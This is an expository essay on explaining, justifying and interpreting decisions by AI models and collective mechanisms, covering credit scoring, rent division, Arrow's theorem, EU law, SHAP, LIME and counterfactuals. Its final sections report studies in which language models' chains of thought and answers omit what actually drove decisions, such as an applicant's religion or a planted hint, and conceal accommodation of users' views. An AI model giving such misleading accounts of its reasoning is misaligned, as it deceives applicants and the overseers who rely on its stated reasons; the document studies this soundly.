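# Explanation, justification and interpretation of decisions in AI and mechanism design

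## AI models, collective mechanisms and the three kinds of account

An account of a decision is any answer to a question about it. Accounts of decisions made by an AI model, or by a collective procedure such as an election or an auction, can be of three kinds. An explanation describes how, or from what, a particular decision came about. A justification appeals to norms to show why the decision is acceptable. An interpretation describes how the system behind the decision works internally, in terms a person can understand. Researchers don't all use the words this way, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) says that AI as a field "has not converged" on the first two. But the questions that the three kinds of account answer are easy enough to tell apart in a concrete case.

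In the United States, a bank that refuses a loan because a computer model gave the application a low score must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision, even if nobody can easily read the model. India's central bank also requires lenders to give their main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank whose model consists of several hundred decision trees might put in the letter: the item that mattered most according to a simplified copy of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards.

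The applicant may want to know how the model arrived at this refusal, including which entries on the form lowered the score. Or the applicant may accept that explanation and ask why it is acceptable to refuse somebody on those grounds. A regulator might ask how the model works in general, for any applicant. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another, and can even harm the bank. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an account in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. That explanation may be correct, but it also gives the applicant an argument to use in court, because it suggests that the model discriminates by age.

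The second case, from *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022), involves no AI model. Three housemates must divide three rooms and a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One possible division gives everyone the room they want but charges housemate 1 the entire rent.

Housemate 1 will presumably object, and could ask three questions. The first is how the division was reached, and the answer is that some rule turned the housemates' stated values into rooms and prices. The second is how the rule works, which takes a description of its steps. The third is why the result is acceptable, and the answer is that the division is envy-free, which means that nobody prefers another person's share, at its price, to their own. Housemate 1 pays $3 for a room they value at $3, a net gain of zero, and would also gain zero from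 a free room they value at nothing. The other two gain $3 each and would lose $3 by moving into room 1. But charging everybody $1 is also envy-free, and gives each housemate a net gain of $2. Envy-freeness can therefore justify either division, but it doesn't explain why the rule produced the first and not the second.

### Trained models and explainable AI

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program. The developers of a trained model instead write a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm sets those numbers from examples. For a credit model, the examples might be records of past loans that show who repaid.

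Some forms of model are easier to read than others. A logistic regression multiplies each item on the application by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Income has one weight, called its coefficient, which a person with some training can look up. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a number, and a short one is easy to follow. The bank's model is harder to read because it adds up the numbers from several hundred trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. It has no coefficient for income, because income's effect on the score depends on the answers to other questions, in a different way in each tree.

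The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes neural networks as passing data through layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength, or weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Engineers do not choose the patterns that the layers come to detect. In an image model, for example, training may lead the early layers to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. The report states that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

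A developer can print out every weight in a model, but the weights carry no labels, and the effect of each depends on many others. Secrecy is a separate, more ordinary obstacle. Górski mentions COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, whose owner could keep the algorithm secret because it was proprietary. Publishing everything would remove the secrecy, but the model would still be opaque. In Górski's view, a refused applicant who received the source code, the weights and the training data would still have nothing to act on.

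Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the decisions of such models understandable to people. It predates the current models, as researchers worked on explanation for expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program, decades ago. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) attributes the field's revival to evidence that many AI applications found few users because of ethical concerns and a lack of trust. The field's working hypothesis is that people who understand a system are better equipped to trust it. Miller describes two complementary ways to help them understand: developers can build systems whose decisions are easier to understand, or they can explain the decisions explicitly. Explicit explanations are often post hoc, meaning that something other than the model produces them after the decision. One post hoc method estimates how much each input affected the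 decision, and another searches for a change in the inputs that would have reversed it.

A post hoc account can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the process that produced the decision. Miller observes that a convincing but less likely explanation may be better than the true cause at winning a person's trust. Such an explanation might suit the explainer, but it wouldn't satisfy the American rule on refused loans.

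European law has increased the demand for accounts without specifying what they should contain. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the "logic" of the processing. Górski points out that this could mean several things: a bare notice that the lender used AI, the weight of each factor across all applicants, the factors that counted in the consumer's own case, or the complete formula.

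### Mechanisms, axioms and honest reports

A mechanism is a rule that turns reports from several participants into one collective outcome, such as a winner, an allocation or a set of prices. Each participant has private preferences that only they know, such as how they rank the candidates or how much they would pay for a room, and reports something about them, truthfully or not. The designer fixes the rule before any reports come in, and it assigns an outcome to every possible combination of reports.

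The economist Leonid Hurwicz pictured each participant at a console with dials, whose combined settings determine who gets what. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, recounts that economists at first meant this as a metaphor for economic life in general. Since the 1990s, they have been designing rules for real institutions, such as auctions of radio spectrum, the assignment of pupils to public schools, and the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. Participants need to know the rules to decide what to report.

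Whether participants should report the truth depends on the mechanism. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by misreporting. In the strongest version, called strategy-proofness, this holds whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Li considers a bidder who values the object at $40. If the highest rival bid is $30, a bid of $40 wins at a price of $30, and so does a bid of $50. Raising the bid to $50 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder pays more than the object is worth to them.

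The lopsided rent division fails this test. Suppose its rule always picks an envy-free division, and housemate 1 falsely reports a value of $1 for every room. The others still want their own rooms, so housemate 1 still gets room 1, but the rule can now charge at most $1 for it. If room 1 cost more, another room would cost less than $1, and housemate 1, who reported valuing all the rooms equally, would appear to envy its occupant. Housemate 1 therefore pays at most $1 by lying, instead of $3 by reporting honestly. This matters for accounts too, because a claim that nobody envies anybody is only as reliable as the reports it is based on.

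People may misunderstand a public rule, and even its operators may. The medical clearinghouse once told applicants that ranking jobs honestly was in their interest, which was false under the algorithm it used at the time. Li thinks this was a genuine mistake. The current algorithm is incentive-compatible for all practical purposes, and the clearinghouse prominently advises applicants to rank honestly, yet 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful ranking.

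Designers state what they want from a mechanism as axioms. An axiom here is a precisely stated norm that a mechanism or its outcome should satisfy, such as envy-freeness or treating all voters alike. The word may mislead readers who know it from geometry, where axioms are supposed to be more or less beyond doubt. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the axioms in his theorem "value judgments".

### Arrow's theorem

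Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can satisfy all the axioms on one short, modest-looking list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) starts with a small example of the difficulty, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three voters rank three options. The first voter's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, there is another option that a majority prefers.

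Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting these conditions:

- The procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the one above.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
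- The collective comparison of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting breaks the second, as Condorcet's voters show. The Borda count gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second. This avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. In Condorcet's example, every option gets three points. Suppose the first voter switches to B, A, C, the second to C, A, B and the third to B, C, A. The first voter still prefers A to C and the others still prefer C to A, but C now beats A by three points to two because the voters changed where they ranked B.

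Critics of the theorem reply that some of its conditions are too strong. Its result could be avoided if voters could grade the options instead of only ranking them, or if certain combinations of preferences were known never to occur. But each of these solutions means giving up a condition or changing the framework, and somebody has to defend that choice. Suryanarayana and colleagues conclude that participants can easily challenge the outcome of a mechanism, and that a good account therefore has to explain the flaws of the alternatives as well as the merits of the result. This inference is fair, within limits, because the theorem only rules out a voting rule that meets all five conditions for every possible set of preferences. When every voter puts the same candidate first, for example, the supporters of another rule have little to complain about.

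### The 2022 survey

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, wrote their survey to bring together research on accounts of collective decisions and to compare it with explainable AI. They tabulate 19 works. Nine are about voting and two about rent division, and the rest range from refugee resettlement to staff scheduling. Fourteen of the 19 draw on norms, and seven include a study with users, but the survey found interpretation "completely absent" from the field. It calls the field explainable mechanism design. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), which is about elections with several winners, uses the term and cites the survey for it.

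Suryanarayana and colleagues also make the disputable claim that explanations and justifications swap their relation to the algorithm between the two fields. In explainable AI, they write, an explanation is an understandable stand-in for the model, while a justification defends the decision without necessarily describing how the model reached it. In mechanism design, in their account, a justification appeals to the norms on which many mechanisms are based.

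## Deciding which kind of account a question calls for

Researchers define explanation and justification differently, even within explainable AI, so whether the two terms swap roles between the two fields depends on the definitions used. Most researchers distinguish describing how a decision was made from defending it. They disagree about whether a defence must accurately reflect how the decision was made, and about what to call an account of a system's internal workings.

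### Competing definitions

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, defines three kinds of agency for machines that act on their own, such as self-driving cars and household robots. A machine has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

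Langley gives the example of a driver who runs red lights and at one point drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. Afterwards the driver says that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, and that saving it had priority over traffic laws. This is a justification, but Langley also expects it to be a true report of why the driver acted. Langley doesn't count plausible stories made up afterwards, or accounts from systems whose behaviour comes from opaque training on large datasets.

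For Biran and Cotton, whose 2017 survey of the field Miller draws on, a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how the system actually made it. Suppose the driver wasn't thinking about the friend and just enjoyed speeding. The ruptured appendix would still justify the drive under Biran and Cotton's definition, but not under Langley's, because the norm about saving lives played no part in the decision.

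Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, express a similar separation in symbols. Their formula for an explanation is

E = I(L(R × F, T))

- F is the set of features, which are the fields of the input, such as {age, height, weight}.
- R is the set of records. A 35-year-old who is 160 cm tall and weighs 70 kg has the record {35, 160, 70}.
- R × F is the whole training table, with a row for each record and a column for each feature.
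- T is the target, the category or number that the model should learn to predict.
- L is the algorithm that results from fitting the table to the target. For a bank, this would be the trained credit model.
- I is the interpretation, a function that takes L and the data and returns a representation of L's logic.
- E is the explanation, by which Rosenfeld and Richardson mean the user's understanding of L.

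In the formula, training on the data produces L, the function I turns L into something readable, and the user arrives at E. A global explanation covers every outcome, while a local one covers a single outcome t and uses a single record r instead of the whole table. Faithfulness is how similar the logic in I is to the logic of L. If the two are practically identical and the user can readily follow them, as with a small decision tree, Rosenfeld and Richardson call the system transparent.

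The formula leaves out justification, which tells the user why they should accept L's decision. A justification needs no link between I and L, so somebody could write one for a model that nobody has been able to interpret. The formula also leaves out the user, which is odd because Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two people to reach different Es from the same I.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define explanation and justification by their purpose in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. An explanation tells people what actually happened in the decision process, so that they understand it. A justification offers reasons for regarding the decision as legitimate, and the affected person should be able to find them reasonable. For example, a bank might explain a loan refusal by telling the applicant that their income is below the level needed to cover the monthly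 instalments. The applicant can still ask who chose that level and why. To justify the refusal, the bank could cite its policy of not exposing customers to risks they can't bear, and the statistics and regulatory guidelines behind the threshold.

Hénin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to an external standard, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues don't think this is necessary, and what matters to them is that the account seeks the recipient's agreement through argument.

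The word "interpretation" causes the most confusion. Miller writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'", and treats an explanation as one way of making a decision interpretable. Broniatowski (2021) argues that the two are different in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the report, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

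Broniatowski's medical example comes close to what the other authors call justification. A model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms and the weight of each, and shows how they add up to that estimate. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. These are reasons to think the recommendation is good. But the match isn't exact, because Broniatowski also discusses a rejected rental applicant. The interpretation in that case is that the applicant has no rental history, which most of the other authors would call an explanation.

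| Author | How a decision came about | Why it is acceptable | How the system works inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langley | Explanation | Justification, if the norms guided the action | No separate term |
| Miller | Explanation | Justification | No separate term |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Local explanation | Justification | Interpretation, leading to a global explanation |
| Tajouri and colleagues | Explanation | Justification | Global explanation |
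| Broniatowski | Explanation | Interpretation, roughly | Explanation |

### Sorting the question

A request for an "interpretation" could therefore produce a list of coefficients or an argument about side effects, depending on who receives it. The word "why" is no more reliable. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two senses of it, "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, and nobody intended them to be. Ball bearings are round because their designers had a reason to make them so. Even then, the designers' reason only explains the shape, and whether it was a good reason is another matter. (Philosophers speak of motivating and normative reasons.)

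It is safer to look at who is asking, what they can do with the answer, and what would make the answer wrong.

The people who ask fall roughly into four groups. Participants are the people the decision affects, such as loan applicants and voters. Decision-makers, such as loan officers and doctors, act on the system's output. Auditors, including regulators and courts, examine the system from outside. Developers build and repair it. Rosenfeld and Richardson divide people more coarsely into regular users, expert users and outsiders.

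Tajouri and colleagues show how much the answer can vary between these groups, even for the same type of decision. They would tell a refused applicant that another €100 of monthly income would have secured the loan. They would tell an auditor that the application broke a limit in the regulatory guidelines. A developer would get each input's contribution to the score and a warning that the model's error rate remains high for applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes.

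The same person can need different kinds of account. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) suggests that a person subject to a decision might ask whether the system is treating them fairly, or what they could change to get a better result next time. The first question calls for a justification and the second for an explanation. The system's builders might want to know whether it is working as intended, which may require examining its internals. They might also want to know whether it complies with equality law, and a description of the internals can't settle that without a norm to compare them with.

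The kind of account needed also depends on what the person can do with the answer. An applicant who can correct a wrong entry or apply again needs to know which entries mattered. One who is thinking of complaining also needs the bank's grounds for relying on those entries. Developers can change the model for everybody and regulators can forbid its use, so an account of one refusal is seldom enough for either.

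*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) examines why the law requires people to give reasons for their decisions. The requirement makes decision-makers more careful, treats the people affected as autonomous, gives them something to contest, and strengthens the authority of the whole system. The paper argues that explainable AI tools serve only the last of these purposes well. Having to give reasons doesn't make a model more careful, and the tools' output doesn't count as an explanation in law. The tools might therefore lead people to trust a system more without making it more trustworthy.

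I would not go quite that far.

People still choose, train and deploy the model, and a duty to give reasons can make them more careful even if it can't affect the model.

The most decisive check is usually to ask what would make the answer wrong, because each kind of account fails in its own way. An explanation fails if the system didn't make the decision that way, even if it sounds sensible. A justification fails if the norm it appeals to doesn't support the outcome, or if the people who receive the justification reject that norm. An interpretation fails if it misdescribes the system's internals.

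Tajouri and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of their income, the cap set by its credit policy. If the true figure were 40%, the cap would not justify the refusal, even if everybody supported the policy. If the figure really is above 45%, the applicant can still object to the cap itself, for instance because it doesn't account for a new permanent job. And if the bank's model didn't use the ratio, the cap might justify the refusal but couldn't explain it.

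Parcoursup, the French university admissions platform, shows what happens when people reject the norm. It uses a well-known matching algorithm, and according to Tajouri and colleagues, its designers believe it fully complies with the law. Most rejected applicants don't dispute its legality, but they believe a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and a legal argument doesn't address that belief. There are about 23,000 formal appeals a year.

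But acceptance alone can't be the test. In another of Tajouri and colleagues' examples, an employer's software rejects everybody who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood, and the employer says hiring nearby supports the local economy. Many people might accept this, but the real motive could be to keep out applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. If so, the employer's statement is false as an explanation. The statement also has to work as a justification, which depends on whether helping the local economy is a good enough reason to turn the other applicants away.

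### Four sample questions

**"Why should I pay the whole rent?"** The housemate who has to pay all $3 is a participant who can accept the division or demand another. A list of the rule's steps would not help with that choice, so the answer has to be a justification, such as that the division is envy-free. This justification would fail if somebody preferred another room at its price, or if the housemates cared more about equal gains than about envy.

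**"Why does the model make so many mistakes about applicants under 30?"** A developer asks this in order to repair the model. The developer needs to know what the model does with such applicants in general, though an account of why it refused one of them might offer a clue. This calls for an interpretation, and if that interpretation misdescribes the model's internals, the repair will probably not work.

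**"Should I follow the advice not to prescribe antibiotics?"** A doctor who asks this has a decision to make and needs a justification, which Broniatowski's points about side effects and resistance can supply. If the doctor knows that the patient is unusually vulnerable to bacterial infection, they also need an explanation that lists the inputs the model used, so they can check whether that vulnerability was among them. A complete answer therefore includes both a justification and an explanation, and either could be wrong while the other is right.

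A customer who has failed an automated credit check might ask, "Which of my data led to the refusal, and how?" This question calls for an explanation, because the answer is correct only if it matches the data the check used and how it used them. The customer could use the answer to correct an error or contest the result. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case of this kind.

### What EU law requires

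The customer, whom the court calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract in Austria for €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK then turned to the Austrian data protection authority.

Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, require organisations that collect personal data to tell people about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information later. Article 22 gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The word "explanation" isn't in any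 of these articles, but Recital 71, a part of the preamble that isn't binding by itself, mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it.

Lawyers had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. In CK's case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that under Article 15 it does. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the key passage, which requires the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. "Principles" here refers to the method of turning data into a credit profile, not to norms. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, much like the American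 rule that a lender must describe the factors it "actually considered or scored".

The legal news service Mondaq reports that the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. If the organisation believes that explaining this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see.

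Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, which Tajouri and colleagues consider relatively rare. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes further, entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, employment and education. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that the right holds even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the company that supplied it doesn't have to answer individual requests.

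Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but few people may be able to use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86 or its starting date. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, so a bank could keep using today's credit model without owing anybody an explanation under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, which makes it even harder to rely on Article 86 before December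 2027. The GDPR rights don't depend on any of these dates.

Tajouri and colleagues claim that EU law requires explanation but not justification. They observe that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require decisions to be justified, and that the AI Act mentions accountability, a related idea, but doesn't use the word "justification". The ruling in CK's case fits this claim. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had used CK's data, but didn't have to persuade CK that refusing a €10 contract on that basis was reasonable. Article 86, which they don't discuss, also fits, because a bank could describe the main elements of a decision even if the decision was unfair.

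But the claim is too strong for EU law in general. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. This is a duty to justify, though organisations will usually justify themselves to a regulator rather than to the customer. Challenging a decision also eventually raises questions about norms. For example, if a credit model puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, EU discrimination law requires the lender to show a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of pursuing it. So a refused customer can get an explanation by asking, but will often have to complain or sue to get a justification.

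## Explaining an AI system's decision

Tajouri and colleagues describe a bank whose model scores the risk that an applicant won't repay a loan from 0 to 1. The bank refuses anyone whose score is above a set threshold. One applicant earns €900 a month, has a stable job and has two recent defaults. The model gives a score of 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan.

A bank can explain why it refused an application without looking inside the model that scored it. It can divide the score among the items on the application, build a simpler model that closely matches the original's scores for similar applicants, or search for a change that would have led to approval. For any of these, it only needs to run the original model on altered applications and compare the scores.

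### Dividing the score

Additive attribution starts from the model's average score across all applicants. It then gives each item a positive or negative contribution, so that the average and the contributions add up to the applicant's own score. Tajouri and colleagues use SHAP, a popular method that takes its rule for sharing out the score from game theory:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The average is 0.4. The low income adds 0.2, the two defaults add 0.3, and the stable job subtracts 0.1. The applicant learns that the defaults counted most against them, followed by their income, which is roughly what the American notice of "principal reasons" is meant to give.

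The sum doesn't include the threshold, so the applicant can't tell how close 0.8 was to it. It also doesn't show how the score would change if one of the items changed. Suppose the model only penalises people who have both a low income and recent defaults. SHAP would split the penalty between the two items, although removing either one would remove all of it and bring the score down to about 0.3. Subtracting the 0.2 for income would wrongly suggest that somebody with a better income would have scored 0.6.

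### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it so that the surrogate only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one in question. For a loan, the steps are:

1. Make several thousand variants of the application by changing some of its entries at random.
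2. Run the bank's model on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less the variant resembles the real application.
4. Find the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few items, that comes closest to reproducing the scores. Errors on heavily weighted variants count most.

In slightly simplified symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

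Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the bank model's score for the variant z, and g(z) is the surrogate's. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real application, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. With 5,000 variants and a model made of 1,000 decision trees, the procedure took Ribeiro and colleagues less than three seconds on a laptop.

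Tajouri and colleagues give an example for a slightly different applicant, who is 30, earns €1,000 a month, and has two recent defaults and a poor credit history:

local score = 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age

The formula gives the direction and strength of each item's effect for people like this applicant, for whom more defaults raise the estimated risk and more income lowers it. The coefficients make sense only if the items are on a common scale.

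The formula omits the poor credit history, even though the model receives it as an input. A surrogate that keeps only a few inputs can drop one that had some effect. It also treats each input's effect as separate, so it would miss a penalty for combining low income with defaults. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that LIME's output is itself uncertain. For instance, a second run can produce different coefficients because the variants are random.

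### Finding a change that would reverse the refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes how the application would have to differ to get a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000. The paper defines such an explanation more generally as a statement that the model gave the score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that it would have given the score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the real ones.

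For an applicant with a low income and two recent defaults, Tajouri and colleagues' counterfactual is a monthly income of at least €1,200 and no defaults in the past year. This gives the applicant a target, and the bank can check it by entering the changed application into the model.

But the applicant doesn't learn whether the income or the defaults mattered more, or how the model combined them. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a bank can help the applicant without revealing trade secrets or teaching them how the model works. Choosing the smallest change also involves judgment, since somebody has to decide whether €300 of income is a bigger change than one default. The nearest counterfactual might involve something the applicant can't change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. For example, if the model penalises low income and defaults only in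 combination, the bank could say that either a higher income or a clean record would have been enough.

A correct counterfactual can also reveal a bad reason for a decision. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who trusts another person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that they wouldn't trust that person if the person had another star sign, but astrology is not a good guide to character.

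### The objection to surrogates

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that a surrogate can badly mislead the people who rely on it. They imagine a law school that selects students with a neural network, based only on their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, a law school entrance test. Plotted on a chart, the network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, while the surrogate's is a straight line. The boundaries almost coincide around an LSAT score of 165 but are far apart at 175, where a grade average of 3.0 would be enough under the surrogate but the network requires at least 3.4. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 who relied on the surrogate could raise their average to 3.1 and still be rejected.

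The best reply is that this misuses the method. Ribeiro and colleagues only claim that a surrogate is faithful near the case for which LIME built it. For an applicant with an LSAT score of 175, LIME would fit a new line around 175. They also suggest measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the model's scores on the variants and showing the result to the user, who would then know if no simple formula fits. A local account can also expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost exclusively in the atheism posts.

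Babic and Cohen respond that fitting a new line for every applicant makes matters worse. Two applicants may receive formulas that contradict each other, so neither formula can be the school's actual rule. They call such accounts "insincere-by-design" and compare LIME to a court clerk asked why a judge denied a prisoner parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that the lack of one was the reason.

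Comparing LIME to a clerk who can only look for patterns in past decisions is too harsh, because LIME can run the model again with different entries. This is like asking the judge to decide the same case with and without the diploma, which would quickly expose a coincidence. Different formulas for different applicants needn't contradict each other either, because a curve has different slopes in different places.

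The objection does succeed against using a surrogate to plan a large change. That change takes the applicant outside the neighbourhood where the formula holds, and the formula doesn't show where that neighbourhood ends. A counterfactual is safer here because the bank can test it on the real model before sending it.

### Reasons in words

A bank could also give the application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. Many of these models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The applicant would then get a written explanation instead of coefficients, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the decision.

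Researchers can check whether a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its decision by changing a single detail of an application and seeing whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons include that detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this with seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications as well as job and university applications. A language model proposed details that might matter and wrote two versions of each application. The researchers looked for details that significantly shifted the approval rate but were cited as a reason in the chain of thought in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

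Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, rejected one and approved the other. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it rejected the first, but reasoned that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the second. Neither chain of thought mentioned religion. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models tested favoured women by about two points, and two models from Google's Gemma family favoured formally written applications by three or four points.

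These effects are small, and most decisions stayed the same. The two versions of an application may also have differed in more than the intended detail, though the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed details for this reason. Still, when a decision did flip, the explanation given to the applicant would usually leave out what had flipped it.

Other researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another said it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, ranging from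 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures come from a language model that judged the texts, and a second automated method gave a higher average of 82.6%.

Young also searched the texts for keywords related to the hints. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained some, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the reason may be that final answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences. A bank that passed on only the final answer would often leave out a factor that the chain of thought had mentioned.

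Even the chain of thought becomes less informative when a model has to look things up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and supplied clues to the user's own views. The clues were either plain summaries or raw material, such as emails or browsing history. They arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked them up. Across all the models combined, answers followed the user's views in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. But for all 15 models, the chain of thought was less likely to record a decision to suit the user if the clue came from a tool or was raw material. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points,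 and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7. This matters for lending, because a model that retrieves a customer's file would get most of its information through tools.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought that omits an influence on the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation. They ran small models repeatedly on questions with hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for two others. More samples hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. Replacing chains of thought that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis often changed the answer, so in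 those cases the text had contributed to the answer despite the omission.

That is a fair criticism of the hint tests, but it would do little to help a refused applicant, who gets only one letter, not 16. A letter that leaves out the detail that flipped the decision omits a principal reason, whether the letter is called unfaithful or incomplete.

### Testing the reason itself

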